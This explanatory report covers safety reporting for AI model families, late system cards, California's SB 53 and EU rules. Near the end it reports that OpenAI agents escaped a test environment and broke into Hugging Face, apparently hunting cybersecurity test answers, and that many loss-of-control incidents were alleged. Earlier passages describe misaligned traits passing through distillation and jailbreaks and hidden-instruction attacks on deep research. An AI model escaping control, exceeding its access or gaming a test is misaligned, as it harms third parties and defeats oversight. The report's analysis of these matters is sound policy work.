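Skills can transfer between models in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was very good at counting letters answered 11,000 unrelated instructions. A student copy of the same model trained on those answers, and its letter-counting score rose by 16.8 percentage points. A student from another developer's family showed no measurable gain, scoring 9.5% against 9.3% for its control. More data can strengthen the effect. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), a measure of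 the teacher's hidden trait rose from 2.0 to 8.5 as the data grew from 10,000 to 60,000 examples.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. In one setting, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50% of answers when given the same standing instructions as in training, but in only 13% without them, close to the original 9%. The effect also vanished when they trained all of the model's weights instead of a small add-on called a LoRA adapter. Tang and colleagues did produce the effect by training all the weights, though in a much smaller model.

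Askin and colleagues passed misaligned behaviour from a teacher model to a student model through harmless prompts. The behaviour transferred even when the student wrote all the training text and the teacher only scored each token. A developer therefore can't rule out an inherited problem by reading the training data. The risk should be greatest when the teacher and student are versions of the same model, and lower for a small sibling trained from its own starting weights.

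### Which results can carry over

A developer can reasonably infer an upper limit on a model's dangerous abilities from tests of another model in its family, if those tests are recent and the comparison leaves a margin for error. This usually works for quantised copies, since rounding a model's weights is unlikely to add knowledge of chemistry. It does not work for a version specialised in a risky field, and a model distilled from a stronger one needs to be checked for skills it may have picked up.

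A developer needs to retest refusals, resistance to hidden instructions, honesty and conduct as an agent on the version it will release. If it releases several quantised copies, it needs to compare each with the original. Filters outside the model carry over more easily, because a developer that keeps the weights private can put the same filter in front of another model in the family.

The tests that need repeating are mostly quick and cheap. A computer can run a few hundred prompts on two models and grade the answers, while trials with biology experts take far more time and money. For Haiku 5.5, Anthropic ran automated chemical and biological tests and tested refusals and hidden instructions directly, but it skipped the trials with human experts and participants because the model was not at the frontier.

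## Why reports appear after the model does

A developer can finish testing a model, decide it is safe and release it, then publish the evidence weeks later. Companies gave roughly this explanation for several late reports in 2025, but outsiders couldn't check it at the time.

### From a finished model to a published report

The developer first has to settle on the version it will release. Training produces a series of checkpoints, or saved copies of the model, and results for one may not hold for the next. For Grok 4 Fast, xAI tested a "near-final" checkpoint. Most of the results in SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* come from the final one. (SpaceXAI is a name under which xAI now does business.)

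Late changes to a model can alter its safety results. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) gives results for an April preview and for the version in general release. The preview broke Google's rules on text content 4.1 percentage points more often than Gemini 2.0 Flash did, and the later version broke them 8.7 points more often. Results for images and for other languages also got worse between the two versions. Google's reviewers found that nearly all the flagged answers were false alarms or not egregious, but the April figures were out of date by June.

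Developers also have to test the model. OpenAI runs tests throughout training and again just before launch, according to its *Deep Research System Card* (2025). Deep research is a tool that searches the web in many steps and writes a report with citations. OpenAI had to create a new test of whether hidden instructions on web pages could hijack it, and to adapt older tests to its long answers. One older test had an out-of-date answer key, so it could mark deep research wrong for correctly listing more of a famous person's children than the key did. People have to find and check such problems by hand, which can easily take until after the launch date.

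Outside testers need a stable version of the model and enough time to test it, so their part of the report is especially likely to be late. Google told TIME that it gave Gemini 2.5 Pro to AISI, the British government's testing institute, only after releasing the model to the public.

Internal review comes next. At Google, evaluators from outside the development team run their own tests, and a Responsibility and Safety Council makes the release decision. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group sets a risk level for each category of severe harm. These reviews have to happen before launch because the company uses them to decide whether to launch. So a company that followed its own procedure already had the main results, and a judgement on them, on the day the model came out.

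The last steps are writing the report and removing details that could help an attacker. Suppose testing takes ten days, review three, writing seven and removing sensitive details two. A company that launches right after the review and then starts writing will publish the report nine days after the launch. If it drafts the report during testing and leaves gaps for the scores, it needs only two days after the review, and could delay the launch by two days to release both together.

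Writing also gets faster with practice. xAI took much of the Grok 4 Fast card word for word from the Grok 4 card, and one sentence still refers to a model called "Grok 4 Code". The company used the same set of harmful requests again in its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026).

### The late reports of 2025

Three prominent releases in 2025 had no safety report at launch. The last row shows a smaller model from one of the same companies.

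| Release | First public access | First safety report | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research (OpenAI) | 2 February | 25 February | 23 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March | 16 April | 22 days |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | About 10 July | Dated 20 August | About 41 days |
| Grok 4 Fast (xAI) | 19 September | 19 September | None |

OpenAI first offered deep research to subscribers paying $200 a month. *We're in Deep Research*, a commentary written at the launch, complained that OpenAI had published no system card and had not explained why. OpenAI had published a card for o3-mini two days earlier, so it knew how to produce one on time.

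OpenAI published the deep research card on 25 February. It began offering the tool to its $20 subscribers the same day (Willison, 2025). The card therefore appeared 23 days after the first customers got access (22 by TIME's count), but without delay for the much larger group of $20 subscribers.

OpenAI said it had tested deep research before the first launch, then used the time before the wider one for further probing by people and automated tests. Early customers needed to know about the tool's risks as much as later ones did, though starting with a small group is sensible when those risks are uncertain. In one test, instructions hidden in images made the tool give a false location in 18.5% of cases before OpenAI added protections and 2.6% afterwards. The card covers both rounds of testing without clearly separating their results, so readers can't tell how much OpenAI knew on 2 February.

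#### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the "experimental" label

On 3 April 2025, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Gemini 2.5 Pro had no safety report because Google had released it as an "experimental" model. She said Google meant to release such models in a limited way, collect feedback and improve them. It would publish a model card at the production launch, covering safety tests it had already run.

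TIME reported that Google had made the model available to all of its hundreds of millions of free users days before Doshi's interview. The company said in a post on X that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap".

On 16 April Google began offering the model as a "preview" and published the card. *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a background paper by the campaign group PauseAI, describes the preview as essentially the same model as the experimental version. If so, the results in the card would have been just as accurate three weeks earlier.

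The card was also short, at six pages by Fortune's count and eight by TIME's, with only a brief section on safety. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quoted the policy adviser Kevin Bankston, who called it "meager" and pointed out that it lacked results from attempts to provoke dangerous answers, such as instructions for bioweapons. A 17-page version with details of specific evaluations followed on 28 April, and reported significant, though not yet dangerous, improvements in areas including hacking. Google published a longer technical report in June. The first model card therefore appeared 22 days after the model, the version with useful detail on severe risks after 34 days, and the full technical report after around three months.

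On 29 August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Their open letter, which PauseAI organised, called the delay "a troubling breach of trust". According to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, they asked Google to:

- define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model
- commit to a set timeline for publishing safety reports on all future releases
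- name the government agencies and other outsiders that test each model, and give the dates of their tests

Google replied that it was meeting its commitments. It named AISI, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as testers.

The signatories had a stronger case on outside testing than on lateness. In the Seoul text, companies promised to assess risks before deployment and to report publicly, but the text sets no deadline for the report. PauseAI itself accused Google of breaking only the "spirit" of the promise to assess risks first. The companies also promised to explain how, if at all, outsiders, including governments, take part in their assessments. Nolan and Kahn asked Google in April whether AISI or its American counterpart had tested the model, and Google did not answer. It answered TIME 157 days after the release.

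Google was not necessarily the worst offender. Joseph Miller, director of PauseAI's British branch, told TIME that the group focused on Google because the company's AI division is headquartered in London.

#### Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast

SiliconANGLE (2025) reported the launch of Grok 4 on 10 July. A week later, xAI had still not published a safety report, and it did not respond when Nolan (2025) asked whether one existed for the article *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the company had run dangerous-capability evaluations but gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, called the missing report "reckless" and wondered which tests xAI had run and whether it had done them properly.

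xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, about 41 days after the launch. Yet on 29 August TIME wrote that xAI had still not released a safety report for Grok 4. TIME probably missed the card, since xAI put the August date in the file's name. If TIME was right, the card appeared some time between 30 August and 19 September, when xAI cited it in the card for Grok 4 Fast, and the lag was 51 to 71 days.

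Customers and officials could have used xAI's test results in July. On a test of practical virology where human experts score 22.1%, Grok 4 with its safeguards removed scored 60% through xAI's developer interface and 71% in the consumer version. xAI had added filters against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons, and had instructed the model to refuse harmful requests. With these safeguards in place, xAI judged the overall risk to be low.

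But xAI was describing its safeguards as they stood in August. Soon after the launch, xAI had changed Grok 4's standing instructions because the model was looking up what xAI or its owner, Elon Musk, thought before giving its own opinion. The card is therefore better evidence about the August product than about the one people used in July. Late reports often have this problem, because developers keep changing the product while they prepare the report.

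xAI did much better with Grok 4 Fast in September, when it published the card on the day it announced the model. Some of the findings were specific to the cheaper model. It scored 0.79 on xAI's measure of political bias, where lower is better, against 0.36 for Grok 4. On the MASK honesty test, it lied 47% of the time when it reasoned before answering and 63% when it didn't. xAI advised developers who needed truthful answers to keep reasoning on and to add an instruction to be honest, and they could follow that advice from the first day.

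### Gemini 4, Grok and Muse in 2026

None of the major American releases of 2026 had a delay as long and as well documented as these. The clearest gap among them was at Google. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reported on 30 September that the company was giving Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Google's post *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explained its safety work on the model 13 days later. The full report from Google DeepMind, which includes sections on independent outside testing, is dated October.

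According to Reuters' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* (2026), Google had no timeline on 1 October for a public release. The public therefore waited at most 12 days for the safety post, and probably not at all if Google timed it for the wider release. The Gemini 4 launch was limited in the ordinary sense, unlike the "experimental" launch of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The model cards for recent Grok models are harder to date. PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026) reported that Grok 4.5 would open to the public on 9 July after beta testing. Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August, and Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* criticised SpaceXAI for a second consecutive release without a model card. Both models have cards, so Forkast may have missed them, or SpaceXAI may have posted them after the launches. The complaint is stronger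 as a criticism of content, at least for Grok 4.5, because the stated main purpose of SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* is to detail the model's capabilities so that customers know where it is most useful.

Meta published *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) on 8 September, the day it launched Muse, its personal agent. The document explains at length how the agent works and how far people can trust it. Meta had described its approach to testing advanced models five months earlier, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*.

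A delay of a few weeks now takes up more of a model's useful life. On 28 October, 15 days after the Argon safety post, Google launched Gemini 4 Carbon, which *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) calls the company's strongest model. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.7 40 days after Grok 4.6. If the Grok 4.6 card had taken as long as the Grok 4 card, it would have appeared after Grok 4.7. It would also have been a poor guide to Grok 4.7, which SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) describes as having a new and larger base model, despite the small change in version number.

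### Which explanations the evidence supports

The best-supported explanation is the companies' own, that they did not regard the first release as the real launch. The dates fit this explanation. Google published its first card when it changed the label on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI published when it widened access to deep research. Both companies seem to have planned this order in advance. The explanation doesn't fit Grok 4, which xAI launched as a finished product and sold to businesses.

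Bankston suggested that Google's report was delayed because the company either had not finished its safety tests or had finished them and was holding the results until the model reached all users. Google has consistently said that it tested the model before release. AISI's late start shows that some outside testing was unfinished, and OpenAI acknowledged that it kept testing deep research after its first launch. But neither fact shows that a company cut its own tests short to meet a launch date. That remains conjecture, and the testing dates that the British parliamentarians asked for would help to settle it.

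Competition almost certainly plays a part. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that companies were under more pressure than before to be first and fastest, and Google's "asap" post is consistent with that. Kahn and Nolan also reported that, under its revised safety framework, OpenAI would consider releasing a model with a "critical" risk if a competitor had already released a similar one.

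Competition explains early launches better than it explains late reports, though. OpenAI faced the same competitors when it released o3-mini with a card and, two days later, deep research without one. In April 2025 it also published a safety report for o3 and o4-mini within a day of their release, the same week that Google finally published its first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A company in a hurry can still publish on time if it treats the report as part of the launch.

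The cost of testing each version explains why small models get thin reports, but not why reports are late. Google relied on its severe-risk test results for Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of running a separate set for 2.5 Flash. But the reports for deep research, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 were late, and these were among their developers' most advanced products, so the companies are very unlikely to have considered them too minor to test. The report for Grok 4 Fast, a cheap model, was on time.

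A developer may also need time to remove sensitive findings, or to fix a weakness before describing it. The White House and Seoul commitments both allow for this. Sensitivity is a good reason to leave out a working attack, but it only weakly justifies publishing nothing for weeks, since a developer can give scores and conclusions without the method. The late reports also contain a fair amount of sensitive information. OpenAI disclosed that testers had got past some of deep research's refusals with role-play, Morse code and deliberate misspellings, and xAI published Grok 4's virology scores. None of the three companies publicly blamed its delay on sensitive findings.

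Fear of legal trouble is the most speculative explanation. A company's lawyers might reasonably worry that a plaintiff or regulator will quote its safety claims against it, and checking every sentence takes time. There is no direct evidence that this delayed any of the three reports. But legal duties might also make a company publish sooner. In the Grok 4 card, xAI mentions that its results cover versions available to customers in the European Union, where new duties for general-purpose models had begun to apply that month, though the timing may be a coincidence.

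Some companies may have believed that the risk was low and seen no urgency. OpenAI publicly said roughly this about GPT-4.1. The late reports are also consistent with this explanation. Google found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached none of Google's critical capability levels, xAI judged Grok 4 to be low risk, and OpenAI's rules at the time allowed it to deploy only models it rated medium risk or below.

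These verdicts would be more credible if the companies had published them at launch. A developer that has already released a product is unlikely to announce six weeks later that it should not have done so. Readers also can't tell whether it reached the verdict before the launch or afterwards, when it had a strong reason to find the product safe.

### When a developer releases the weights

xAI could rewrite Grok 4's instructions within days because it ran the model itself. If it had released the weights, people running their own copies could have ignored the new instructions and left out the filters.

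Suppose 1,000 people a day start using a model with a serious flaw, and the developer discovers the flaw on day 22, while preparing a late report. If the developer hosts the model itself, it can fix the flaw for all 22,000 users after they have used the flawed version for an average of 11 days each, or 242,000 days in total. If they instead downloaded the weights and keep using their copies for the rest of the year, the average rises to 354 days and the total to about 7.8 million. Some people would switch to a corrected version, but anyone who wants the flaw, such as a criminal who has found that the model helps with malware, has good reason to keep the old one.

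Publishing weights lets outsiders test a model without waiting for the developer to grant access, which partly makes up for a missing report. The added risk from a late report may also be small if the model is much weaker than others already available to download. But independent researchers need time and money to repeat a full set of dangerous-capability evaluations, and people will be downloading the model in the meantime.

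The developer can avoid most of this, while giving up little, by first offering the model from its own servers, then publishing the report, and releasing the weights after outsiders have had time to read it.

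## What California and other US rules require at release

Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has required developers to publish a report no later than the release of any model the law covers. The promises that companies made at the White House and in Seoul set no deadline for publishing a safety report.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a broader bill, SB 1047. An analysis by a California Assembly committee calls the new law "much narrower" and its approach "very light-touch". Under the law, developers write most of their own safety rules but must publish and follow them.

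### Which models and developers the law covers

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". If the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties.

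Under the statute, the total includes computing used for "the original training run" and for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning ..." that the developer applies to an earlier model. The think tank Carnegie Endowment (2025) reads the clause the same way. For example, if a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations for the first run, the model is just below the threshold. If the developer then uses 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, and the law covers the model.

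SB 53's compute test is harder to dispute than OpenAI's description of GPT-4.1 as "not a frontier model". It doesn't depend on whether the developer sells a stronger model. But outsiders often can't tell whether a missing report breaks the law, because they don't know how much compute the developer used. The law partly accounts for this by requiring California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered.

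As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach the same capability, so a fixed threshold also covers fewer models at that level. The legislature wrote in its findings that, in the future, models from smaller companies or "behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk", and that another law may then be needed.

### The deadline and the contents

A report is due by the time the developer deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. A developer deploys a model when it lets anyone outside the company use it, change it, copy it or build it into other software. The only exception is access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model.

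So a label such as "preview" or "experimental" doesn't postpone the deadline. If SB 53 had been in force in March 2025 and had covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google would have struggled to justify publishing its safety report 22 days late, since most of the free users who got the model presumably wanted to use it rather than evaluate it.

Small trials are harder to classify. Google's cybersecurity partners had access to Gemini 4 Argon about two weeks before Google published its safety post. A report was due on the first day of that access if the partners were mainly using the model to protect their own systems, but not yet if they were mainly evaluating it.

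A developer's internal use of a model doesn't trigger a public report. Large frontier developers instead send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law.

SB 53 calls the public document a transparency report, and a system card or model card can serve as one. Its required contents depend on the developer's size:

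| Developer | What the report must contain |
|---|---|
| Every frontier developer | The developer's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, languages, types of output and intended uses, and any general restrictions on use |
| Large frontier developers, in addition | Summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments made under the developer's framework, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and other steps taken to follow the framework |

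The items in the first row would fit on an ordinary product page. Only the items in the second row amount to a safety report. The law doesn't specify any tests for them, so a developer summarises whatever assessments its own framework calls for. If the framework lets the developer rely on tests of a reference model, a few sentences like those in Google's Flash cards might be enough.

The law also covers only a narrow range of harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. A developer can therefore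 leave out bias, everyday honesty and most tests of hidden instructions. Many of these results can't safely be inferred from a flagship model's results, so a small model's report could comply with the law and still omit what its customers most need to know.

Developers may redact a report where necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

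A large frontier developer that fails to publish a compliant report, or doesn't follow its own framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only California's Attorney General can sue to collect it. For the smallest companies covered, with revenue just above $500 million, the maximum for one violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The statute doesn't specify whether each day of delay is a new violation. If it is, the maximum penalty for a report published 40 days late would be $40 million instead of $1 million.

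The penalty section doesn't mention smaller frontier developers. They must publish the basic report, but SB 53 sets no fine if they don't.

### Five releases under the law

The compute rule and the words "substantially modified" decide what happens to the rest of a model family. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of text: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. An invented flagship with 1 trillion weights, trained on 20 trillion tokens, therefore takes

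6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

Suppose a large frontier developer sells this flagship and four relatives:

| Release | Operations that count | Report due? |
|---|---|---|
| Flagship with 1 trillion weights | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| Small model with 100 billion weights, trained separately on the same text | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Distilled model with 100 billion weights | Between 1.2 × 10²⁵ and 1.7 × 10²⁶, depending on how one reads the law | Probably not |
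| Quantised copy of the flagship | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Probably not |
| Point update with another 3 × 10²⁴ operations of training | 1.23 × 10²⁶ | Only if the change is substantial |

The clearest gap is the separately trained model. It would need no report unless the developer trained it on about eight times as much text, even if it were as capable as a flagship from the year before.

Whether the distilled model exceeds the threshold depends on whether the compute used to train its teacher counts. Training the student takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. The developer also has to run the teacher on the same text, at about two operations per weight per token, which adds 4 × 10²⁵. The total of 5.2 × 10²⁵ is below the threshold. Including the 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations used to train the teacher raises the total to about 1.7 × 10²⁶, which is above it.

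The statute counts earlier training when the developer modifies "a preceding foundation model". A student model that starts from its own weights is hard to describe as a modified teacher, so the lower totals seem the better reading. If the developer instead deletes some of the flagship's weights and trains the rest, the phrase fits well, and the flagship's compute probably counts. When Google describes a small model only as "built off of" or "based on" Gemini 3 Pro, a reader can't tell whether the law would treat it as a modified version of the flagship or as a new, much smaller model.

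A quantised copy keeps the flagship's weights in rounded form, so it stays above the threshold. It's unclear whether the copy counts as "new" or "substantially modified", because the statute defines neither term. Each large frontier developer must describe in its framework how it decides when a change is big enough to require a new report. A developer that looks at capabilities would probably exempt quantised copies, but one that looks at behaviour might have to include some of them, since Kadadekar found that some copies refuse far less often than the original. People who download a model and quantise it themselves haven't trained a frontier model, so they probably don't have to produce a report.

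The test a developer writes for itself also applies to point updates. The statute doesn't require comparing an update with the last version that had a report, so a developer could make a series of small changes without ever reaching its own limit. Once published, the test binds the developer, because the law requires large developers to comply with their frameworks.

It is also unclear whether a company that fine-tunes someone else's downloadable model counts as a frontier developer. The compute rule includes the original run, so the fine-tuned model could exceed the 10²⁶ threshold even if the company does little training itself. But the definition refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", which suggests that only the company's own training counts.

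California could settle some of these questions as it implements the law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), the Carnegie Endowment's guide to implementation, lists which companies to cover and how detailed frameworks should be among the early decisions that will shape the law for years. It also recommends that the state strengthen its capacity to check companies' claims. More detailed frameworks would help most with quantised copies and point updates, because a precise definition of a substantial change would let outsiders see when a report was due. They would not help with small models below the compute threshold.

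### Compliance frameworks and the first accusations

Companies must follow the frameworks they publish, so they have reason to be careful about which document they put forward. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and sabotage by AI and loss of control over it. The framework sorts models' capabilities into tiers and describes how Anthropic approaches mitigations. Anthropic uses it to comply with SB 53 and similar rules, and keeps its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it considers best practice.

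Anthropic supported SB 53 and wrote that the law would stop companies from quietly abandoning their transparency practices. That effect is limited because Anthropic has a voluntary policy separate from its compliance framework. In February 2026, it dropped its promise to pause development from the voluntary policy. A company can also weaken its compliance framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

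A company may not be able to choose which of its documents are legally binding. The statute defines a framework as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and a voluntary policy could also fit that definition. A court might still accept the company's choice, since holding companies to their voluntary policies would discourage them from promising more than the law requires.

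#### GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, the Midas Project, the watchdog group that had questioned Google about Deep Think, made the first public accusation under SB 53. It argued that OpenAI had broken the law with GPT-5.3-Codex because SB 53 made OpenAI's framework binding, and OpenAI had not put in place the misalignment safeguards that the framework required for a model rated High in cybersecurity.

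Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said it was complying with the law and argued that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's transparency laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation.

This dispute was about safeguards. Critics based their case on the High rating in the system card OpenAI had published for the model. Without the card, they would have found it much harder to accuse OpenAI of breaking its own rules. Ambiguity helped OpenAI, so other companies may conclude that vague frameworks are safer to publish than precise ones.

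#### Missing risk tiers

In September the Midas Project made a second accusation, this time about the contents of reports. OpenAI had promised in its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, to assess each new model for cyber offence, chemical to nuclear threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, and to assign it a risk tier from one to three in each area. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra gave no tiers.

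Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said that under SB 53 "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are", but that a company must then follow the rules it chose. OpenAI replied that it was confident it complied. It described its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit regulatory requirements.

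OpenAI's defence is strongest for cyber risk. It had rated Astra Critical, the highest level under its Preparedness Framework, so readers could see how dangerous OpenAI considered the model even without a tier. The defence is weaker for loss of control, which the framework doesn't cover as a separate category, according to the Midas Project. The Astra card does include tests of how the model behaves when it works unsupervised, and OpenAI could argue that these cover loss of control. But it would still have to explain why it didn't publish the tier it had promised.

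If OpenAI assigned tiers but left them out, the summaries in its cards may be incomplete. If it never assigned them, it may not have followed its framework. The law allows a penalty in either case, up to $3 million for three releases if each counted as a single violation.

### The case against OpenAI

California has brought no known enforcement action over a late or missing safety report. Its 2026 investigation of OpenAI arose from a cyberattack in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. KQED reported that the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released. According to Hugging Face, the agents seem to have been looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

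California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack and other incidents involving OpenAI's models, and broader monitoring of whether AI companies comply with California law. Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the subpoena, served on 30 September, sought more information about the security and risks of OpenAI's models.

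On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that the state alleges about 700 agents took part in the attack over two and a half days. According to the complaint, OpenAI had acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support a claim under it. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the return of improperly obtained money, and the surrender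 of related profits. It also wants court orders to change how OpenAI operates, which could matter far more to the company than an SB 53 penalty.

Bonta alleges in the suit that OpenAI publicly promised strict control over its experiments while it knew, or should have known, that its test environment was flawed. A company could face the same accusation over a reassuring sentence in a system card. SB 53 itself prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

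OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone (2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*) that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack, but the complaint accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages.

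The duty to report starts with deployment, so even a complete transparency report for GPT-5.6 Sol would not have told the public about the unreleased model that took part in the attack. In August, before the investigation became public, OpenAI had asked California to close part of this gap by requiring companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stronger cybersecurity standards throughout development. The company had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

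Darren Kimura, who runs the AI-control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could form a "moat" around established companies, since smaller ones would struggle to pay for the extra staff and technology. He also thought the protections might be necessary. The moat argument depends on which companies the new duties would cover. If California applied them only above $500 million in revenue, start-ups would be exempt, though a company growing past that line would face a sudden cost. OpenAI's proposal dealt with what happens before release and would not by itself require more reports on small or updated models.

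### New York, Illinois and the White House accord

New York and Illinois have followed California with laws that Ziosi and colleagues say were inspired by SB 53. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A developer that sells nationwide already has to meet California's deadline, so the other two laws affect its release reports mainly if they cover more models or require more information.

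New York's legislature tried to cover more models in the version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that it passed in June 2025, which included models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of computing. Regulators and developers would not have had to decide whether a teacher model's training counts towards its student's total, but models that cost less to distill would still have been exempt. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law, SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year after SB 53.

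The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Three days later, Duball described it as a self-regulatory framework that companies were only beginning to adopt.

The accord is voluntary, so it creates no legal deadline for a safety report and doesn't extend California's duties to models below the compute threshold.

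## What European Union rules require at release

The European Union's rules cover smaller models in a family than California's SB 53 does, because the EU's strictest duties start at a tenth of SB 53's training-compute threshold. But the main report goes to a regulator, the European Commission's AI Office, and the public may get only a summary or nothing.

A developer has to read three texts together. The AI Act is law, and its duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets those duties, though only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret them authoritatively. The Code of Practice, which contains the deadlines for safety reports, is voluntary, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act.

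### Two tiers of model

The Act's lower tier covers general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The Commission's rough test is whether a model was trained using more than 10²³ operations and can generate language, or images or video from text. Developers must keep technical documentation, including test results, and provide it to the AI Office on request. They must also give information to companies that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties.

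The upper tier covers models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model is in this tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must also test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from attackers. Models in this tier get no exemption for having an open licence.

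The Commission's rules specify how to count compute for a distilled model, which SB 53 does not. A developer that distils a small model excludes the compute used to train the teacher but includes the compute used to generate private training data, even for samples it threw away.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which is often before training begins. It can argue at the same time that the model isn't among the most advanced and so belongs in the lower tier. It must support this argument with evidence and can't base it on its safeguards. Its duties continue while the Commission decides.

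The Commission doesn't tie "most advanced" to a fixed level of ability, so a cheap model of a given ability becomes easier to exempt each year. The White House commitments had a similar weakness, but under the EU rules the Commission decides whether a model has fallen behind the frontier. The Commission can also place a model below the compute threshold in the upper tier, and can change the threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's 2026 priorities.

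### When a version counts as a new model

The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with its large pre-training run, the stage that builds its general abilities. Anything the same developer does to the model afterwards is part of the same model. The law firm Orrick concludes in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) that the original developer's later changes never create a new model. Point updates, quantised copies, specialised versions and longer-reasoning modes therefore all count as the same model as the flagship, whatever they are called.

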